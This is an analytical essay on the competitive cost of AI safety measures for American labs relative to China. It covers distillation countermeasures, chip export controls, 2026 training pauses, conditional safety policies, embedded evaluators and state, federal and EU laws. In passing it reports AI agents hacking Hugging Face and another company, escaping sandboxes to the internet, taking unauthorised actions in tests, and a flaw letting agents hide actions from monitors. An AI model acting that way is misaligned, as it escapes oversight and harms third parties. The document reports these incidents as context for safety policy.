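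The other part rests on Parrack's estimate that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast. If each doubling of compute raises speed by the same percentage, an American company that halved its research compute would still do research about 1.3 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart. On this view, its lead would keep growing even after the cut.

Over the past three years, Chinese companies have lagged American ones by an average of seven months, and the gap seems to have shrunk recently. If they really worked at little more than half the American speed, as the 1.9 figure implies, they would fall almost six months further behind every year. They must be making up the difference in some other way, most likely by following American companies. The 1.9 figure is therefore a better guide to what would happen if Chinese developers had nobody to follow than to what will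 happen next year.

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China could pool its compute in a single project while American companies remain rivals. Parrack says each American company could match half of all Chinese compute with a small fraction of its own. This looks too optimistic. If the US has nine times as much compute as China, half of China's compute is about 5% of the two countries' total. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each had about 7% to 10% of the world's AI compute on average. Such a company would need roughly half of its compute or more to match the Chinese project.

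A pooled Chinese project could therefore compete with any one of these companies, though not with all American developers together. Pooling would be difficult because the chips belong to rival companies, are of different makes, and in some cases are in other countries. But the Chinese government may be better able than the US government to order companies to share.

American companies also risk misjudging the pace and falling behind by accident. Their compute advantage is more reassuring here, because they could put more compute back into research. At 1.9 times the Chinese speed, a company two months behind would catch up in a little over two months. Parrack adds that even at equal capability, the United States could run several defending systems for every attacking one.

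This recovery assumes that the Americans notice quickly and can get their chips back from customers, who may have contracts for them. In a fast takeoff, two months might be too long. The remaining danger, a failure of export controls, is more serious because Parrack's whole case depends on America keeping its compute advantage.

### Copying agents, and attempts to stop it

Chinese developers have probably copied *agentic coding* most eagerly, the skill of writing and testing software over many steps with little supervision. About 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report came from MiniMax, which concentrated on this skill. Alibaba's later campaign also targeted software engineering, and Xiaomi collected customers' coding sessions. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking in agentic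 coding.

A narrow gap in agentic coding is especially worrying for safety. AI research consists largely of writing software, so a good coding agent can help build its successor. Hacking also requires many of the same skills. If Chinese developers are already close to the frontier in agentic coding, American companies can wait less time than their seven-month lead in general ability suggests.

American companies have started to make their models harder to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and use filters to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic also charges for requests that Claude refuses as suspected distillation. The company says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in less than 1%. These figures come from the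 companies themselves, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round its defences.

There are already several ways to get training data from American models. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through computers in other countries, and some of them sell their users' questions and Claude's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved substantially when trained on these reconstructions.

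ChinaTalk explains that hiding a model's reasoning does even less to protect agentic coding. When Claude edits a file or runs a test on a customer's computer, the customer can see what it did. A follower can record those actions, run the finished code to check that it works, and train its own model on the successful examples.

The measures seem to have had some effect. An anonymous source told Reuters, in a report carried by The Business Times, that Zhipu missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because of better safeguards against distillation. Moonshot has been slower too. Kyle Chan said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that the safeguards would mainly delay smaller updates, which depend on post-training, whereas a shortage of compute would delay the big new models. Moonshot denies that distillation produced the gains in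 Kimi K3 and credits changes to the model's architecture.

Blocking distillation might cost Anthropic about 5% to 7% of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times. At October's rate of sales, that is $4 billion to $6 billion a year, at least 160 times what Scott Alexander allowed for safety testing. Only part of this is a safety cost, because Anthropic also wants to stop competitors from copying its product. But the decision to block distillation shows that the company will accept a large loss of revenue when it thinks its lead is at stake.

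The measures also weaken one of the arguments for slowing down. Chinese developers currently follow the American frontier, so they would probably slow down if American companies did. If Anthropic and OpenAI cut them off completely, they might fall 13 months behind, but they would then advance at their own speed, and American restraint would affect them much less. Supporters of pacing therefore can't count on both the full 13-month lead and Chinese developers slowing down whenever American ones do.

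Being cut off might even help Chinese developers in the long run, by forcing them to do more original research. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" if it didn't learn to be original. The former ByteDance researcher quoted by AI Under Heaven said that some laboratories had distilled Claude "just to be fast" instead of building what they needed themselves. They may now have to build it, but that would take time, and they would be short of chips while they did it.

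### Doing more with fewer chips

Chinese developers have found ways to save compute. DeepSeek invented a method that reduces the memory a model needs to process long texts. Zhipu's GLM-5.4, released in November, has 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models three or four times that size. If independent tests confirm this, a shortage of chips may hurt Zhipu less than the compute ratios suggest.

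However, China would gain on the United States this way only if its developers found such methods faster than Americans do or kept them secret. Epoch AI sees little reason to expect Chinese developers to be faster, because a company with more chips can test more ideas. Chinese developers also usually publish their models, so Americans can study the improvements. By IFP's figures, a method that halved the compute needed for a given result would gain China 3.25 months if only Chinese developers used it, and nothing if everyone did.

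If American companies halved their research compute, they would test fewer ideas, and China's share of new methods would probably rise a little. But Chinese developers would also have fewer American ideas to borrow.

### What export controls change

The number of chips that reach China could matter more than any of these safety measures. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander cites IFP projections of how much compute each country would add in 2026 under different policies. The table shows these projections in months, using IFP's value of 3.25 months per doubling.

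| Policy | American compute added for each unit of Chinese compute | Lead from compute | Lead if Americans also halve their research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls without smuggling | 31 | 16 months | 13 months |
| Export controls with smuggling | 10 | 11 months | 7.5 months |
| Open sales of advanced chips | about 2 | 3 months | none |

The months show the lead that would eventually result if these ratios lasted, since the chips added in one year are only part of what each country has. Distillation could shorten each lead by up to another 6.5 months. American companies could halve their research compute under strict controls and still have a longer lead than they would have at full speed with smuggling. The same cut would eliminate the lead from compute if sales were open.

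In January 2026, after Alexander wrote, the United States approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's better chips, but Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy it. 80,000 Hours reports that the companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards. These cards are normally used for gaming and fall just within the export limits.

Since 19 November, a Commerce Department rule has addressed the larger loophole by covering data centres abroad that rent large amounts of advanced compute to Chinese companies. Some operators that already do so need permission to continue after 17 February 2027, which officials will decide case by case. Nvidia has also introduced technology to track where its chips are, which should make smuggling harder.

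According to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, IFP estimates that rented chips abroad provide nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. If the United States cut off all the rented chips, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would rise from 16 to about 21, and the American lead from compute would grow by a little over a month. If it stopped the smuggling too, the ratio would reach 29 and the lead would grow by almost three months, which would nearly offset the lead lost by halving American research compute. This gain is an upper limit, because no government catches every smuggler and Chinese companies will look for new suppliers. Middlemen may be able to rent compute in Japan or Kazakhstan, and Moonshot is already looking in Europe.

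The rule will hurt some companies much more than others. Moonshot trains mostly on chips it rents abroad. If it loses all access to them, it expects to take a year or more between major models instead of six months. One source thinks its next main model, Kimi K4, may not appear until mid-2027. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips. They are also under less pressure to release new models than start-ups, which need them to attract investors.

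Chinese chips can't fill the gap yet. Blablová and Rahman (2025) found in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese hardware was catching up in processing power and data transfer but still faced major bottlenecks. Memory remains one of them. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making a type of memory that its South Korean competitors first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Paul Triolo told VOA that it would be clear in 2027 whether Chinese systems can handle long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western ones.

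The chip controls give American companies more room to slow down for now, but that room depends on politics and on how fast Huawei improves. Anthropic's *2028* treats the controls as a main reason for America's lead and calls for Washington to close the remaining loopholes. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of holding such beliefs like a religion and ignoring evidence against them. The delays at Zhipu and Moonshot are some evidence that the controls work in the short run, but they don't show what China's chip industry will be able to do in five years.

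### The charge of inconsistency

Alexander accuses some opponents of safety rules of not taking their own argument seriously. If they fear losing a few months to China, they should worry far more about selling it chips than about testing models. The rules he considered would shorten the American lead by only a few days, whereas open chip sales could shorten it by most of a year. Yet David Sacks, who opposed safety regulation as Trump's adviser, also worked to loosen export controls.

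80,000 Hours makes the same complaint about Sacks and about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has warned that China is "nanoseconds behind" and wants to sell it more chips. Both men may have had financial reasons for their positions, though that wouldn't make their arguments wrong. Huang's company makes the chips, and the New York Times found that Sacks held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while he was shaping policy (Sacks says ethics officials approved this).

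Their best argument is that selling chips to China helps keep the world running on American technology, which is what Sacks wants. If Chinese developers use Nvidia's chips, they also write their software for those chips, and Huawei loses customers it needs to pay for developing better ones. A ban might extend America's lead in models for a few years but then leave it with a strong competitor in chips. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) notes that Chinese policymakers now have an incentive to build a fully self-reliant chip industry. The Chinese government apparently believes part of this argument too, since it kept out the H200 to protect Chinese chip makers.

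Alexander replies that China will build its own chip industry whatever America sells it, as it has done with other technologies. Beijing's refusal of the H200 supports him, because it shows that Chinese officials won't let their companies become dependent on American chips even when they can buy them. American customers are also short of chips, so each chip sold to China is one an American company can't use.

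Some people argue instead that a shortage of chips makes Chinese engineers more inventive. Alexander asks these people whether America should then impose very strict safety rules on its own companies, since the rules would also leave those companies with fewer chips. He says the people he asks quickly lose interest in the argument.

Sacks's position is consistent only if he cares more about the market for American technology than about a few months' lead in models. He could then still object to safety rules that make American AI expensive or hard to use. But he couldn't object to a six-week training delay on the grounds that every month counts, because he is willing to give up many more months of that lead to sell chips.

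## What American companies have given up for safety so far

In 2026 several American companies paused training or held back models for safety reasons. Their later experience is the best evidence so far of what companies lose by doing this, though much of that evidence comes from the companies themselves, and their announcements don't include figures for lost sales.

| Step | Company | How long | Stated reason | Sign of a loss |
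|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept Mythos from the public | Anthropic | February to June | Risk of misuse, especially for hacking | Part of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account |
| Paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release | OpenAI | Two weeks in August | Securing test environments, better monitoring | "Great cost", no figure |
| Paused some training and new product features | Anthropic | Several weeks in summer | Unauthorised actions by Claude during tests | None visible |
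| Paused training of its most capable models | OpenAI | 11 days, to 1 October | A model had reached the internet | "Real competitive cost", no figure |
| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Planned for October, successor out by late November | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | Anthropic had the stronger public model for some weeks |
| Postponed pretraining of its next model | Anthropic | At least six weeks, to January | A higher standard of safety | Too early to tell |
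| Keeps each new frontier model out of capability research | Anthropic | 14 days per model | First step towards a speed limit on self-improvement | Probably small |

### Mythos

Anthropic announced in April that Mythos was too dangerous for public release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to invited organisations for defensive security work. Fortune (2026) called this an unusual stance for a company preparing to sell shares, but one that could benefit the company in the long run. OpenAI similarly withheld GPT-2 at first in 2019, fearing people would use it to write convincing fake text.

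On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. According to The Next Web, it topped every major benchmark and briefly made Anthropic the clear leader among publicly available models. Anthropic took the lead despite waiting about four months, though an earlier release would presumably have put it further ahead.

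Holding back Mythos hasn't obviously hurt Anthropic's revenue either. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $16.8 billion in the third quarter, which thezvi gives as 45% more than in the second. That implies about $4.7 billion for the first quarter and $11.6 billion for the second. Revenue more than doubled while most customers couldn't use the company's best model. It might have grown faster with Mythos on sale, but a company short of chips can serve only so many customers, so holding back a large, expensive model may cost it very little.

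Three days after the release, Anthropic switched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off for all customers. The Commerce Department had put export restrictions on the two models, and Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports from the prospectus that Anthropic disabled them to be sure of complying. The government later lifted the restrictions. Because the shutdown was a response to those restrictions and not voluntary restraint, it should not count toward what Anthropic has given up for safety.

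### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, five weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, the company said it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it made the announcement. Many research jobs involving Astra, its next flagship model, also had to wait until they met a stricter security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

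OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost". The only outside estimate covers a small part of this, the computing power used to investigate the attack, which experts told Fortune (2026) had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. At its third-quarter rate of sales, OpenAI brings in $15 million in a little over three hours.

The new controls also impose a permanent burden. OpenAI now uses AI models to watch other models during training and testing. When a monitor raises an alarm, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models being watched. Anthropic's filter against weapons requests adds about 1%, so monitoring agents seems to take far more computing power than screening chats. The 20% applies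 only to the work that OpenAI monitors, not to all of its computing, but a company that gives its agents more work will need that extra computing power for more and more of what they do.

On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that, around the end of August, the company disclosed that it had itself paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. It did so because of two incidents in late July, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test. Given its length, the pause may already have been under way when Axios reported Anthropic's view.

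Anthropic's pause in some AI training was fairly serious. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved around 150 product engineers, nearly 3% of its staff, to security, reliability and privacy. Product teams stopped developing new features, and the reassigned teams could return only after meeting set security conditions. Customers might have noticed the lack of new features more than the pause in training, because new features reach them sooner than new models do.

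OpenAI paused again on 20 September, this time halting training, evaluation and any tool use by its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company sent teams of agents to attack its own research environments to test the defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, broke out of their closed environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they had found and resumed training on 1 October.

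*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that one of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on, and that the tool's maintainers have since released a fix. The fix makes even people who have never used ChatGPT a little safer. OpenAI also diverted staff. Its president, Greg Brockman, said it had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint" after the Hugging Face attack (Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*).

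The two pauses lasted a total of 25 days. If every American company had stopped all progress for that long, it would have used up about 12% of a seven-month lead over China. The actual loss was much smaller, because only one company paused each time and the one that paused in August continued smaller training runs.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and Muse

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it halted the release because its researchers were worried about the model's unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. By late November it had released two newer models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, according to *AI #196*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. Customers therefore waited one or two months longer than planned for a new flagship, which is a real loss in this market but a much smaller one than the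 word "shelved" suggests.

OpenAI has also put off its stock-market listing until 2027. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that Altman cited safety concerns. It's hard to be confident that safety was the reason, because a company losing some $10 billion a quarter could have other reasons to wait.

The evidence that Meta has given up much for safety is weaker. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. A month earlier, Meta had disclosed that Muse hacked another company during a security test, after a misconfiguration gave it internet access. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so a delayed model costs it less in immediate sales than it would cost OpenAI or Anthropic.

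### Six weeks and 14 days

Anthropic has delayed the main training run for its next model from November to January, the largest voluntary safety step so far that wasn't prompted by an incident. Amodei says the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). In the meantime, it trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make theft harder, and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller experiments continue, and Amodei acknowledges they will make up some of the lost time (UA.News).

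Shortly before the six-week delay, METR, which had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a six-week delay loses as much progress as Anthropic made in about 12 weeks a year earlier. But even if the company did nothing during those six weeks, it would still advance about 1.8 times as fast over a whole year as it did before (46 ÷ 52 × 2 ≈ 1.8).

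Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on the capabilities of later models. Lotz reports that Amodei calls this experimental and a small first step. Safety research is exempt. Anthropic can keep using the old model during the wait, so the time lost depends on how much better the new one is at research. If the new model would let researchers work 20% faster, they could do 14 days of work in 11.7 days, so Anthropic would lose a little over two days per wait. If the new model would double their speed, Anthropic would lose a week.

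The rule therefore requires little sacrifice now and would require more as AI takes over more of the research, which is when Amodei thinks slowing it down will matter. He compares the rule to the control rods in a nuclear reactor and thinks the period may grow.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. This is poor evidence that investors don't mind a delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. The broker Yorkville Ives also published a favourable first report on the company, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese version of the outlet's analysis. The shares had also been recovering from a fall below their initial price of $83. Even if the delay caused the entire rise, investors may have welcomed it for the sake of profit rather than safety. Each new model costs more than the last, and Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor,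 argues that a slower race would make it easier for investors to see how the companies will make a profit.

### Who gained in the meantime

If restraint is expensive, some competitor should have profited from it. The clearest candidate is Anthropic, which gained when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. In October, thezvi considered Claude Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available and expected it to stay so at least until OpenAI released GPT-6.2. By the end of that month, Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year, up from an average of about $67 billion a year in the third quarter. No one knows how many of the new customers would have chosen GPT-6.1.

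The summer pauses have not visibly hurt revenue so far. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in the third quarter, but OpenAI's revenue rose 49% from the second quarter, from $6.7 billion to $10 billion, and Anthropic's rose 45%. Customers in August were paying for models that had finished training months before. A pause affects sales only when the next model arrives late or turns out worse. Anthropic's six-week delay will not show up in sales until well into 2027.

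Google did not wait for its rivals either. It released Gemini Neon in the autumn, and Mowshowitz describes the response as remarkably positive.

It is much harder to find a Chinese company that benefited. Kimi K3 fell in the Artificial Analysis ranking during the same weeks as OpenAI's first pause and probably most of Anthropic's, and the best Chinese model was still well behind in late November. American companies slowed down a little and Chinese developers did not catch up, but chip controls were probably delaying Zhipu, Moonshot and Tencent at the same time. The result might be different if American companies paused in a year when Chinese companies could buy all the chips they wanted.

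### Promises that depend on competitors

How the companies would act under pressure matters more than what they have done so far, and their written policies allow them to set aside their safety commitments.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework, which sets the safeguards the company requires for dangerous capabilities. The clause lets OpenAI loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to make sure that it would not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective. OpenAI now considers the framework outdated for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.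 The company said in August that it was rewriting the document, so it may change or drop the clause.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures had not kept up with its models. It dropped that promise in version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now commits to delaying a dangerous model only while it has a significant lead over competitors, and it can end the delay sooner if it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

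Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of OpenAI and needs five months to make a new model safe. The old policy would have required it to wait all five months, but the new one would allow it to go ahead after two, before the model was safe. The leader does almost exactly this in the mathematical model of the race described earlier, where it uses its whole lead for safety and no more. The relevant lead is usually over another American company, and it is much smaller than the lead over China.

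Such conditions have some merit. If only Anthropic waited the last three months, OpenAI might release an equally dangerous model first, and Anthropic would have lost its position without preventing anything. A weaker promise that a company will keep is also more useful than a stronger one it would predictably break under pressure. But the protection disappears when competition is closest, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Two companies with such policies can also release each other from their duties, since each can point to how close the other is.

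Altman took a firmer line in September, writing that pacing would be "well worth this cost" and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he also saw no need to wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law. OpenAI had begun to write a *safety case*, an explicit argument that a training run will be safe, before any large reinforcement learning run likely to raise a model's capabilities much. Altman's position is hard to reconcile with a policy that makes allowances for what competitors do, although the 2025 clause does rule out changes that would add much risk.

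Both companies have recently gone further than their policies require. thezvi took Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company would admit embedded evaluators but would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own, and thought the document understated the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Weeks later, Amodei announced the six-week delay without first asking OpenAI to do the same.

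### Is the restraint real?

Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at the University of Cambridge, called OpenAI's August announcement "the case for safety by press release". She asked whether voluntary safeguards work without government oversight (tbreak). Critics have three main complaints, some stronger than others.

One complaint is that OpenAI and Anthropic continued to release advanced models after calling for a slowdown. They did, according to a Washington Post report cited in the Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Altman wrote in September that "pacing" had never meant stopping. The August pause applied to training and not to models already on sale, which makes sense because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test and not in use by customers. The complaint is stronger when applied to the autumn as a whole,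 because pausing for 11 days and releasing a stronger flagship two months later shows that a company can stop, but not that it has slowed down.

Another complaint is that restraint is good for business. Withholding Mythos advertised how powerful it was, and calls for caution may attract both customers and recruits. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes "responsible AI company" as a market position rather than a moral one and says that Anthropic had no binding commitments left by April. thezvi is less critical. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to.

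These critics may well be right about motives, but when companies are rewarded for restraint, it costs them less, which helps the case for asking for more of it. Tech Trenches' title suggests a worse problem for Anthropic, that it keeps promises only while it can afford to. Evidence from 2026 can't refute this, because the company was rich and at or near the front of the field all year. It postponed its training run less than two weeks after raising $81 billion.

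The strongest objection is that outsiders can't check what the companies gave up. They don't know when Anthropic's postponed run was originally due to start, and they can't be sure why it was postponed. According to its prospectus, Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available, which the company expected in December (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). A developer waiting for chips might postpone a large training run until January even without safety concerns. Nothing suggests that this was Anthropic's reason, but outsiders can't rule it out. OpenAI's record gives more direct cause for suspicion. WYSO reports that independent researchers found further incidents with its agents, which they say the company knew about and kept quiet.

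The companies have the same problem with each other. In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI complained of making "consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and gave its September pause as an example. It wants shared capability thresholds that a developer may pass only after showing it has sufficient safeguards. The main test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

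To tell when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI proposes to use *perplexity* alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

perplexity = 2^H, where H is the model's average surprise in bits.

OpenAI published its own perplexity figures over time, although it called them competitively sensitive. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Publishing the figures is a small sacrifice, and more useful to other companies than another statement of concern. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that companies calculate perplexity in different ways, UA.News reports. The result depends on the test text and on how a model divides it into pieces, so a company could probably choose a method that made its progress look slower than it was.

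### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are the companies' most direct answer to the criticism that nobody can check what they do. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with them, and six technology companies signed a White House accord in September that recommends similar steps for the whole industry. Little about the evaluators' work is public so far, but two reviews in 2026 give some idea of what outsiders can find when a company gives them access.

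The first is METR's review of Anthropic, which produced the estimate that the company's models were improving twice as fast as a year before. A company about to announce a slowdown would be unlikely to choose to publicise that figure. The second is a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the repairs.

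That last detail shows that the arrangement is still far from an audit. A bank examiner who found a problem in the accounts would return to check whether the bank had fixed it and could impose a penalty if it hadn't, whereas METR works by invitation. An evaluator with an employee's access could settle some of the disputed facts quite easily, such as when Anthropic first scheduled its training run, how many chips it then had, and what its engineers did in December. It would be harder to establish what the company would have done without the safety concern, since the people who decided may have had several reasons.

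Outside evaluators could also make conditional promises more credible. Anthropic's policy depends on whether it has a significant lead, which Anthropic currently judges for itself, despite its obvious interest in finding that the lead has gone. An outside organisation working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI could tell each company whether the other was really about to overtake it, without passing on technical secrets. Both companies would have to agree to this, and it would not show how close DeepSeek or Alibaba was, because no Chinese developer has offered evaluators the same access.

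## How laws and bills assign the costs

Outside evaluators can enter an American AI company only if it invites them, and a company can drop a voluntary promise when a competitor gets close. A law could fix both problems for every developer it covers. But Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026, so the binding rules came from a few American states and the European Union.

### Money or time

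Disclosure duties cost a developer a little money because staff must write up safety plans, test results and incidents. The leading companies mostly do this already.

Mandatory tests mainly add expense if the developer can run them alongside other work, but mainly cause delay if a release has to wait for the results. In June 2026, Donald Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before wider release. AI Central's *Free to Build* reports that an earlier draft had a 90-day window, which the White House shelved after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against it. The order is voluntary, but the episode suggests that companies object more to delay than to the price of the tests.

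Outside audits at the company's expense also cost mainly money, unless auditors are scarce. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* gives the example of a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. A developer facing a similar shortage could have the money for an audit and still not get one in time.

Waiting periods delay developers but impose almost no other burden. Only developers that break the rules pay fines, which can be too small to matter. At October's rate of sales, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every six and a half minutes. Liability makes companies pay after something has gone wrong, though a court can also delay a company by ordering it to stop.

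### The main texts

California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, pay for a yearly outside audit, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. A violation that caused harm could have brought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. Opponents warned that the bill would help China. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, he instead argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

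In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to "outrace" China, championed it in the Senate. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called it "far too blunt an instrument" because states would lose the power to act while the federal government had no policy of its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the moratorium.

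Newsom signed a milder California law, SB 53, in September 2025. A developer that has used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. If the developer also has more than $500 million in yearly revenue, it must publish and follow a safety framework. The law protects whistleblowers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't require outside audits or let the state block a model. Anthropic supported the bill, saying it would have preferred a federal law but that AI would advance before Washington acted (The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*).

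New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to SB 53. Large developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

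The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026. It goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to undergo independent audits, which IAPP's *A View from DC* calls its main distinguishing feature. Under California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, private bodies licensed by the state would have certified developers, and a certified developer would have had a defence if sued over harm its model caused. Developers would in effect have paid for an inspection to reduce their risk of paying damages.

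The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Every provider must document its model and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk", and its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's October sales rate, 3% of a year's turnover would be $2.4 billion. In Europe, the argument over cost was about competitiveness in general. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked Brussels in July 2025 to postpone parts of the Act for two years, but the duties on general-purpose models took effect on time.

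In the White House Accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. No court can enforce the accord, which the Associated Press described as a promise to "self-police". Trump has cited the danger that China will catch up as a reason for light rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei welcomed the accord but said that a single company breaking its promises would be enough to endanger the public.

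The most developed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It would require large developers to pay for yearly audits. The largest would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their precautions are good enough.

| Text | Who has the main duties | What they must pay for | Mainly money or time | Status in December 2026 |
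|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million | Safety plan, audits, holding back unsafe models | Both | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Federal moratorium | States, which could not have regulated AI | Nothing | Neither | Removed by the Senate in July 2025 |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | Disclosure, incident reports | Money | In force since January 2026 |
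| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers, much as in California | Disclosure, faster incident reports | Money | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Disclosure, outside audits | Money | Passed by the legislature in 2026 |
| SB 813 (California) | Developers that choose certification | Inspection by a licensed private body | Money | Introduced in 2025, apparently not law |
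| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ calculations | Documentation, tests, security | Mostly money | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations, in tiers by revenue and spending | Disclosure, audits, ongoing verification | Money, and time if the government restricts a model | In committee, under revision |
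| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, outside auditor | Money | Voluntary |

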